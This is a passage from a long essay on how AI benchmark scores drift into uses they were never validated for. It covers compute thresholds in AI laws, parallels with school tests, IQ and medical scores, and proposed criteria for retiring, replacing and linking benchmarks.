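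$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

Real errors would overlap, so the true share would be lower, but still above 10%. The same design makes more sense when the consequence is mild. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended several thresholds, including one for training compute. Meeting any one of them would bring a system under additional scrutiny, so a dangerous system would avoid it only by meeting none.

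In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a proposed law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. Its summary calls for independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and for a ban on the most dangerous ones. The summary gives no compute figure or benchmark for distinguishing the most dangerous systems from the rest, and requiring tests does not by itself establish which results should lead to a ban.

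### A benchmark, a proxy or an agency

A law that named a benchmark and a passing score would be as predictable as one that used an IQ cutoff. But a benchmark written into a statute would be hard to replace, so naming one is a poor choice unless somebody can change it quickly.

A compute threshold stays useful longer, though it also needs updating. The three laws and bills differ in the legal consequences they attach to the threshold and in who could change it.

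| | Compute threshold | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notification, testing, risk reduction | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | $10^{25}$ | A pause, then a charter | The head of the new department |
| S. 2938 (bill) | $10^{26}$ | Federal testing | The Secretary of Energy, if Congress approves |

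An outdated threshold will stay in force longer when more people have to agree to change it. But giving one official full control over the threshold, as Wilkins says the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, lets that official decide which companies need permission to operate.

A broad definition lasts longest, because "able to help make a biological weapon" will mean the same in ten years. It leaves validation to an agency, which has to choose the tests, show that they measure the ability and justify the cutoff. An agency may be the right body to do this if it has enough staff and access to the models. S. 2938 takes a cautious approach to superintelligence. In the text on Congress.wiki, a programme would first collect test results and assess the risk, and the Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent framework to Congress.

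The evidence favours using compute to decide which models to examine and tests chosen by an agency to decide what to do about them. Neither is yet good enough to be the sole basis for a criminal ban. LawAI also recommends periodic reviews, a capable body to make the updates, and a clause in the law that states its purpose. For Article 51, such a clause could settle whether the compute threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute, or fall as models need less compute to reach a fixed level of danger.

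## What the cases share and whether they are typical

The table compares the cases from the previous sections. MELD is there for contrast, because researchers tested it for its new use before hospitals had to rely on it.

| Case | Original purpose | New use | Inference that lacked evidence | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tests | Estimate what pupils know | Reward or sanction schools | That gains on the test are gains in the subject | Researchers who used a second test | Congress relaxed the federal rules in 2015 |
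| Value-added scores | Measure pupils' progress | Dismiss teachers | That the teacher caused the gain, and that dismissals would help pupils | Statisticians and Houston's teachers | Houston agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores nobody could verify |
| IQ tests | Find pupils who need special teaching | Decide whom a state may execute | That a score above 70 shows enough culpability | Clinicians, then the US Supreme Court | Near the cutoff, courts must consider other evidence |
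| SOFA | Describe organ failure | Rank patients for ventilators | That it predicts survival among people who all need a ventilator | Intensive care researchers | A revision in 2025, again meant for description |
| MELD | Predict survival after a liver procedure | Rank patients for donor livers | Only that it served women as well as men | Transplant researchers | New formulas in 2016 and 2023 |
| METR's time horizon | Track the length of software tasks that models can do | Date the automation of AI research | That success on software tasks carries over to research | METR's staff and outside statisticians | New tasks, and direct estimates of research speed |
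| SWE-bench Verified | Compare models on coding problems | Predict the automation of programmers' jobs | That fixing small bugs stands for an engineer's work | Epoch AI, METR and OpenAI | OpenAI dropped it, and later its replacement |
| Tests in company safety policies | Show what models can do | Decide which safeguards a model needs | That staff surveys can rule out a danger once models pass the tests | METR | Outside reviews, partly redacted |
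| Compute thresholds in law | Describe the size of a training run | Decide which models a law covers | That the same compute keeps indicating the same capability | The drafters of the EU AI Act | The European Commission may update the threshold |

The people who noticed problems with a benchmark were seldom the ones relying on its scores. The main exception is OpenAI, which had used SWE-bench Verified in its safety policy before auditing the benchmark.

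### How use drift happens

Familiar units make it easy for people to use a score for purposes it was never validated for, even when nobody is dishonest. A school result in grade equivalents looks like a count of months of schooling, and a time horizon of four hours looks like half a working day that a company no longer has to pay for. Nguyen and Fithian's abstract measure of ability gave almost the same picture of progress as METR's chart, but a newspaper is unlikely to report an ability score of 3.1.

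People also check a score less carefully when they have nothing to compare it with. Transplant officials already had a score for the waiting list, so researchers could show that MELD predicted deaths better. In Kentucky, comparison with the national test showed that the state results were inflated. Forecasters of automated AI research had no direct measure of research speed to compare with METR's chart until METR estimated that speed at Anthropic.

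Caveats then get lost as other people repeat the number. Coast FM, for example, described METR's doubling of task length as AI getting "twice as good". Researchers also drop caveats from each other's work. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Its creators said it measured knowledge a model had picked up in training. A later paper, which introduced an updated version, described MMLU and two similar benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", something none of their creators had claimed.

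Finally, an institution that has to treat many cases alike needs a number and tends to use an existing one. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* argues that public benchmarks have become "institutionalized examination and selection devices", much like the exams that admit people to universities and civil services. But this need doesn't always lead to drift. The transplant system needed a number as much as any state legislature did, but researchers could check a candidate score against its records of deaths on the waiting list. Most of the other institutions had no such records when they adopted their scores.

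### Whether ordinary benchmarks are better

All of these cases are well known, some of them because something went wrong, so they could make benchmarks in general look worse than they are. But well-known benchmarks also get much more scrutiny than ordinary ones. OpenAI paid 93 programmers to review problems from SWE-bench, and statisticians outside METR have reanalysed METR's data.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. The researchers searched six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for papers published up to 2024 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts analysed the 445 that qualified.

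| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some problems at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

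Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, which can introduce hidden limits. For example, a mathematics exam for pupils without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it will not predict performance with large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

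A benchmark may be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, and the survey leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The survey does show that, for almost half of the benchmarks it covers, somebody who wants to use the benchmark for a new purpose has no existing validity argument to build on.

### Whether the labels match the scores

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues compared benchmarks' labels with models' results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 measuring abilities such as reasoning and 39 measuring safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. They set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems and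 compared the rankings on the other 48.

Ability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores did not distinguish two separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly, and some pairs labelled "bias" or "refusal" hardly agreed at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did.

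One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias but seems to measure mostly reasoning. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can know. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a buyer may take what is largely a reasoning score as evidence of fairness.

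Weak agreement between two safety benchmarks does not show that either is at fault. Bias has many forms, and a model can show one without showing another. But a user who needs to know about one form cannot rely on the label "bias" to find the right benchmark.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements. They took five safety benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies and separated each one's prompts from its scorer, the model and instructions used to judge whether a response is unsafe. They then ran every set of prompts with every scorer on 13 open models. One benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the responses to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked 12% to 45% of the same responses. Overall, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts, though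 Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this as only suggestive because they tested so few models.

The safest and least safe models kept their places under most combinations, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A law that required developers to pass "a recognised safety benchmark" would therefore give them considerable influence over their result, because they could choose the benchmark.

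*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) reported a plainer kind of fault in an audit of nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. In a set of 96 tax questions, the scorer deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read \$259,487.13 as almost \$26 million and marked it wrong. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored three models' unchanged responses. Each model's number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91, and the order of the models changed. Another benchmark's scores left out questions for which a model had given no usable answer. One model had given none for 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58% to 47% when Xiao and Cai counted those as failures.

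The audit covered benchmarks whose workings could be inspected, not a random sample, so it cannot show how common such errors are. It does show that gross errors can survive in published benchmarks. None of the four studies measures how often people use scores for a new purpose. Together they suggest that the famous AI cases are not unusually bad, since many benchmarks have little evidence to support even their original use.

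### Where models differ from human test-takers

Most of the theory in the earlier sections comes from testing people, and parts of it do not apply to language models. An IQ score has a definite meaning because the test's publisher has tested it on a sample of the population. Language models have no comparable population. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. If someone uploaded 500 more variants of one model, every percentile would shift, although no model had become better or worse.

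Family resemblance also makes samples smaller than they look. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and members of a family have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models. With 23 models in six families and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 7. A study of 23 unrelated pupils would be small, but a study of 7 would hardly be worth doing.

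A test also has to work the same way for everyone who takes it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the underlying trait and $g$ the group that a person belongs to, it requires

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, people with the same level of the trait should have the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to. Developers can easily upset this by training on a test's subject. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a model that improves by ten points in law gains about 176 correct answers, and one that improves by ten points in chemistry gains about 30. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to conclude that legal training had given the first model more general intelligence.

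An exam for people can leave out skills that all the candidates already have. A medical licensing exam, for example, doesn't need to test whether a doctor can find the relevant line in an untidy patient record, but evaluators can't assume that a model can do this. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a study in which scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled real clinical records.

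AI benchmarks also go out of date faster than IQ norms, which publishers can keep current by renewing them every decade or two. A benchmark can become outdated before anyone has finished validating it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old.

However, testers can run some checks on models that they can't run on pupils. They can put the same question to a model a hundred times, reorder the answers, or give several models the same extra training so that they start the test equally prepared. Kane's chain of inferences can also be applied without a population. Norms, percentiles and correlations work less well without one, and defenders of benchmarks rely heavily on correlations.

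### The argument from correlated scores

Those defenders have a serious reply to most of the criticism, which is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Almost any benchmark may therefore be a good enough guide to general capability, whatever its label or faults. Epoch AI compared the benchmarks in its database and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and still 0.68 for those in different fields.

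Such results are the case for placing every model on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The paper concedes that one number does not really capture what a model can do, and adopts it mainly for simplicity.

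*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested how well a single number describes a model's performance, using 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. When Zhu held back a work benchmark, a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, but only with the linear methods, which fitted best. The work benchmarks did not form a distinct group by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

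That average is impressive, but much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. METR's results cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and almost any test would rank the newest above the oldest.

A buyer usually chooses among models from the same few months. If $r$ is the correlation across all models, and the buyer's candidates have a spread of scores $u$ times as wide as the whole set, the correlation among the candidates is roughly

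$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If $r = 0.75$ and the candidates' scores are spread a third as widely as those of all the models, the correlation among the candidates, $r'$, is only 0.35. When scores are jointly normal, two benchmarks with correlation $r$ rank a random pair of models in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This probability is 77% for all the models but about 62% for the buyer's candidates, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

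*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found something similar in practice. It compared how 23 open models ranked on common-sense benchmarks with how they ranked on eight tasks that require the same kind of everyday knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. A model's rank differed by six places on average, and the two top-three lists typically shared at most about one model. Repaired versions of the benchmarks, with bad questions removed or reworded, predicted performance on the tasks no better than the originals. The models were fairly small and some of the tasks had only a few dozen questions, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models.

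The reason the scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations. Models may have one deep ability, so that a model that improves at anything improves at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that improve together only because customers want them all and companies pay to improve them. Either would produce much the same correlations. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second in a pattern peculiar to Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than their overall level suggested at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at advanced mathematics and working with images.

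If the second explanation is even partly right, a past correlation may not hold when a benchmark is put to a new use. A company that needs a high score on one benchmark to win a contract can work on that benchmark alone, much as Kentucky's teachers prepared pupils for the state test.

### When a general score is good enough

The defenders are right about some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether models have improved greatly over three years can use almost any unsaturated benchmark, though an average of several is better. The campaigners who cite METR's chart mostly need to show only that improvement. A regulator could also use a general index to decide which models deserve closer testing, as the EU does with training compute, because the closer testing can correct a mistake.

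Correlation with other tests can't support claims about how well a model does in absolute terms. If test preparation adds ten points to every school's result, the schools' ranking and the correlation with any other test stay the same, but every school looks better than it is. An employer who takes a score of 80% to mean "can do 80% of the job" is making an absolute claim. What a score implies about usefulness depends on the work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, which is useless unless it is almost never wrong, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be valuable even if it seldom succeeded. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in schools, hospitals and software companies where systems with strong scores often proved less useful than expected. These cases were selected, so they don't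 give a failure rate for deployments in general.

A general score is also too imprecise to rule out a particular danger. Suppose a company uses a model's general index to predict its score on a hacking test, and the index predicts that score as well as the average did for Zhu's work benchmarks. The typical error is then about $\sqrt{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.48$ standard deviations. A model predicted to score half a standard deviation below the danger level has about a 15% chance of being above it. That chance falls to 1% when the prediction is 1.1 standard deviations below the danger level, but few leading models would be that far below, so the company would do better to run the hacking test.

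A general index cannot replace tests of how a model behaves, either. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A hospital and a company that trains security staff might want different balances between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a single number would not show which model suits each.

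## Criteria for retiring or replacing a benchmark

AI companies usually retire a benchmark by no longer mentioning it. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that companies then stopped publishing MMLU scores, presumably because the scores had stopped rising. Quietly dropping a benchmark may be enough for product announcements, but it doesn't help anyone who still relies on the scores for another purpose.

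### Proposals for withdrawing benchmarks

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a formal procedure. By deprecating a benchmark, they mean advising people not to use it on current and future models. They list seven grounds:

1. Saturation.
2. Contamination.
3. Statistical bias. If nearly all the cases in a test for spotting anomalies are normal, a model can score well by calling everything normal.
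4. Many wrong answers in the answer key.
5. An obsolete task, such as unscrambling letters in a benchmark that gives this as much weight as reasoning about causes.
6. Invalid assumptions. One popular test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, but real users often need it to combine several.
7. Semantic drift, when words or labels change their meaning after people have written the test.

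The researchers set no numerical limits and expect the list to develop through precedents, like case law.

Their procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the benchmark's makers or an outside body check it against the seven grounds and consult its users. Contamination may require only partial deprecation, in which the makers fix or remove some items and publish a new version. An obsolete task usually requires full deprecation. In the second phase, the makers write a report with their reasons, a timetable, alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. In the notification phase, they announce the decision where they first published the benchmark, mark it in catalogues much as journals mark retracted papers, and contact users whose evaluations may no longer be sound.

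Much of this comes from a 2022 scheme for deprecating datasets by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, which included a standard report, a timeline, a right of appeal, checks by publishers and a central archive. Announcing a deprecation doesn't work well on its own. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers often keep using deprecated datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers, and recommends giving each dataset a permanent web page to hold its deprecation report. San Joaquin and colleagues expect benchmarks to be easier to withdraw than training data, because developers can run a new test on existing models without retraining them.

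Under one proposal, the European Commission's AI Office would keep lists of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. It would notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published results by a deadline.

San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a partly fictional retirement report for the original SWE-bench as an example. The deprecation would have taken effect in November 2025, with SWE-bench Verified as the alternative. OpenAI stopped using Verified three months later. A retirement report should therefore also set a date for reviewing the replacement.

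### How to measure saturation

Of the seven grounds, researchers have studied saturation most systematically. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked through 61 model reports from major developers, added widely cited benchmarks, and kept 60 text-based ones with clear rules and usable leaderboards. A team of 23 researchers then recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, size and question format. The study's saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

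$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items. An index near 1 means the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and size. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks under two years old and 55% of those over five, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Multiple-choice benchmarks saturated about as much as open-ended ones. Keeping the questions private also made no detectable difference, but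 the evidence for this is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private.

The index also depends heavily on the square root of $n$ in the formula, which Akhtar and colleagues chose so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. If the best model scores 81% on 500 problems and the fifth best scores 77%, the index is 0.90. With $n$ in place of its square root, it would be 0.09, which counts as low in the study. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, although the order of all 60 stayed much the same. The index is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to examine first, but a rule that retired every benchmark above 0.7 would be arbitrary.

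Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as necessarily bad. If the leading models all score near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, they may have mastered the task. The benchmark can no longer rank them, but the conclusion that they can do the task still stands. Alternatively, the benchmark may have lost resolution. Real differences remain, but the test has too few items, or too few hard ones, to detect them, so it needs more or harder problems. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top scores cluster well below the ceiling. In that case, a later generation of models may separate again.

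### Judging the use instead of the benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend different lists for different contexts, but their seven grounds mostly describe faults in a benchmark or its task. In the cases from the earlier sections, each use needs a separate verdict. PSA tests are still useful for monitoring cancer patients, and schools can keep a biology exam even though it should not decide who gets a diploma.

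*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected questions about Taiwan so that models available on 24 August would score between about 47% and 75%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The questions were quickly becoming too easy for the leading models but still ranked mid-scoring models correctly, so a single retirement date would be wrong for one group or the other.

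Different parts of a benchmark can also deserve different verdicts. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, far more than in the test as a whole. These errors were tolerable for comparing models' overall scores in 2023, but not for a safety team using the virology questions to judge whether a model might help make a biological weapon.

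Some researchers avoid formal retirement by letting a benchmark's influence fade. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark in an overall score by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates models, how many models have taken it, and how recent those models are. A benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from old models (0.3), gets a weight of only 0.054. When the leading models' scores converge, the weight falls towards zero and the old results remain on record. This works for saturation but not for contamination, because a benchmark can separate models well when some of them were trained on the answers.

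### Six criteria

The following criteria are drawn from the cases and are not an established standard. They apply to each use of a benchmark separately. There are four possible remedies. Users can restrict a benchmark by giving up one use and keeping others. Its makers can repair it by correcting the items or the scoring. Another test can replace it for a particular use. If no sound use is left, the makers should retire it and keep it only as a record.

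| Criterion | Evidence that triggers it | Usual remedy | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated argument for the use | Nobody who relies on the scores can set out the inferences and the evidence for each | Restrict until the adopter supplies them | SOFA in ventilator plans |
| Error too large for the decision | The margin of error exceeds the distance to the cutoff or to a rival | Restrict in close cases, or repair by adding items | An IQ score of 71 |
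| Too many faulty items | A review finds about as many faults as the leading models have failures | Repair if enough sound items remain, otherwise replace | SWE-bench Pro |
| Contamination | Models recall answers, or do clearly worse on fresh items of the same kind | Replace the items | SWE-bench Verified |
| Broken link to the criterion | Scores rise but the real-world outcome does not | Restrict to claims about the test's own tasks, or replace | Kentucky's state test |
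| Harm traceable to a fault in the test | People with the same score have different outcomes for an irrelevant reason | Repair, or retire if repair fails | MELD and women |

Reynolds suggests a practical way to set out the argument that the first row requires. For each inference, the user records the starting point, the conclusion and the supporting evidence, then checks that each conclusion is the starting point of the next inference. An emergency may not leave time for this. A hospital that has to ration ventilators tomorrow can use an unvalidated score provisionally, as long as somebody records what happens to the patients and reviews the rule afterwards.

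Whether the error is too large depends on the decision. If a model scores $p$ and the distance to the cutoff is $d$, the number of items needed to keep a 95% margin of error within that distance is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a score of 80%, a distance of 2 points requires 1,537 items, and a distance of 1 point requires 6,147. Adding items does not remove an error that they all share, such as the outdated norms of an old IQ test.

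Time horizon results can pass this criterion for one use and fail it for another. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time was much more robust than individual models' horizons, so the chart can support claims about the long-run trend even when it cannot rank two similar models. METR in effect applied the table's remedy when it marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and kept the rest of the chart.

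It is more useful to compare the share of faulty items in a benchmark with the share of problems the best models still fail than to set a fixed limit on faults. In MMLU, 6.5% of questions were wrong when leading models were failing between 7% and 12%. In SWE-bench Verified, 16.4% of problems were faulty and the best models failed 19.1%. In SWE-bench Pro, about 30% were faulty and the best models failed 19.7%. In each case, faults could account for much of the apparent room for improvement. The same faults would matter far less if the best score were 40%. OpenAI observed after its second audit that AI agents can now inspect problems and tests in depth. This is making reviews cheaper, so users have less excuse for adopting a benchmark before auditing it.

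Contamination justifies retiring or replacing a benchmark only if scores drop on new items by more than chance would produce, and the new items are as difficult as the old ones. Keeping the new items private protects them from direct copying but does not stop developers from training on similar material, so a private benchmark also needs periodic checks.

The link between a score and an outcome needs checking again whenever developers change how they train models. A score that no longer predicts the outcome may still accurately measure performance on the benchmark's own tasks. For example, a SWE-bench score still measures how often a model's code passes the benchmark's tests, even if a maintainer would reject that code.

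The last criterion applies Messick's tracing condition. When a harm comes from something other than the test, such as the shortage of small livers for small patients, replacing the test will take time and money without removing the harm.

### SWE-bench Verified under two uses

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a small model has really improved from 30% to 45% on SWE-bench Verified, and a customer wants to choose between two leading models that score 81% and 80% on it.

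| Criterion | Small model, 30% to 45% | Leading models, 81% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Stated argument | Simple: the model is better at small Python repairs | Must also cover the customer's own work |
| Error | Margin of 6 points for a gap of 15 | Margin of 5 points for a gap of 1 |
| Faulty items | The ceiling of 84% is far above both scores | The ceiling may hide a real difference |
| Contamination | Possible if the new version has newer training data | Could reverse the order |
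| Link to the criterion | Not needed for a claim about these tasks | Maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass |
| Harm from a fault | None known | The customer may buy the worse model |
| Verdict | Keep, after a check on fresh problems | Replace |

(The margins treat the two sets of results as independent. A comparison problem by problem would narrow them, but rarely enough to make a gap of one point convincing.)

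The verdict for the small model depends on whether it learned from the output of a larger model that had memorised some of the fixes. If it did, part of its 15-point gain could also come from memorisation. Testing it on fifty new problems would not measure the gain precisely, but would probably show whether most of it had disappeared.

### Checking the replacement

A replacement needs to pass the same criteria for the same use, including those its predecessor did not fail. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of both faulty tests and contamination. When it recommended SWE-bench Pro, it gave evidence about contamination. Cases were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later audited Pro's tests and withdrew the recommendation as a result.

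A replacement can also be too easy from the start. METR published its enlarged set of time-horizon tasks at the end of January 2026 and already described it as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. Adding longer tasks can also change the meaning of the scale, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with plots that show how human time relates to difficulty for AI, particularly when a benchmark grows in this way.

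Desai and colleagues have released the scores from their study of 56 benchmarks, so the makers of a new benchmark can check it with little effort by running it on some of the same models and comparing the rankings. If a new test of refusal ranks the models much like existing reasoning tests and unlike other refusal tests, its makers should find out why before anyone relies on the label. Passing this check would not show that the new test predicts anything outside the laboratory.

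### Running both tests on the same models

When a school district changes its test, it needs an overlap period in which some pupils take both the old test and the new one. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the change in scores comes from the test. AI evaluators need the same kind of overlap when they replace a benchmark, and they have less time to arrange it.

A developer can withdraw a model at any time, after which outsiders can no longer test it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement, based on 22 retirements at three providers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. The base version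 of GPT-5 is due for retirement in December 2026, so anyone who wants its score on a new benchmark has to test the model before then. Open-weight models are safer because anyone can download and keep their files, so every overlap between an old benchmark and its replacement should include a few.

METR's change of tasks in January 2026 is a good example of an overlap and its limits. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models and published the old and new figures side by side. Some of the others were no longer available, and models as old as GPT-2 would have needed different software to use the tools. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models.

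METR had also moved to new testing software, which could have changed the results. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were within the published intervals. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change.

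### Linking the scores

Once enough models have taken both tests, linking can relate the two sets of scores. Suppose five models have these results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 19% |
| B | 58% | 21% |
| C | 66% | 33% |
| D | 74% | 37% |
| E | 82% | 40% |

The simplest method treats scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from the average. If $x$ is a score on the old test and $y$ the equivalent on the new one,

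$$y = \bar{y} + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x-\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages and $s_x$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations. The averages are 66 and 30, and the scores on the new test are spread 0.75 times as widely, so

$$y = 30 + 0.75\,(x - 66)$$

A threshold of 80% on the old test becomes 40.5% on the new one. A later model that never took the old test but scores 45% on the new one has an old-test equivalent of 86%.

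Those figures are less exact than they look. Leaving out one model at a time and repeating the calculation gives thresholds from 39.6% to 42.9%. The highest comes from leaving out model E, the only one above the old threshold. An overlap should therefore include several models near the threshold, even if some of them would not otherwise be tested.

The method also assumes that both tests measure much the same thing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses benchmarks to compare what AI services offer for their price, reports a median rank correlation of 0.81 between the benchmarks it uses to put models on a common scale. The weakly correlated pairs all combine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with older tests of knowledge. A formula could still convert scores between two such tests, but the converted score could be far from what the model would get by taking the second test.

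Even when the tests are similar, the link may differ between developers. Claude models, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted from their general capability. If all the linking models came from one company, the formula would carry that company's strengths and weaknesses into everyone else's scores. Evaluators can check for this by calculating the link separately for each company's models.

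### Setting the threshold again

Linking preserves the position of a threshold, along with any mistake in it. If 80% on the old test had no good justification, the equivalent 40.5% on the new one has none either. Whoever is responsible for the rule should ask again what happens to models or people just above and below the threshold. If a company's threshold is a condition, such as a model being able to help a novice make a known weapon, the company needs a new argument about what passing or failing the new test shows, and it doesn't need an equivalent score.

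Old thresholds should stay in force until the new ones are ready, unless the old test no longer supports the decision. Nobody should apply the old thresholds to the new test, as the change from SOFA to SOFA-2 shows.

### What to keep

A retired benchmark is still useful as a record. Its makers should keep the items, the scoring program, every version number and the deprecation report, and allow access for research and legal investigations, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. Results for each item matter more than overall percentages, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them routinely. If a later audit finds 40 bad questions, anyone with item-level results can leave those questions out and recalculate every score in minutes. With only the percentages, they would have to rerun every model, which is impossible for models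 that no longer exist.

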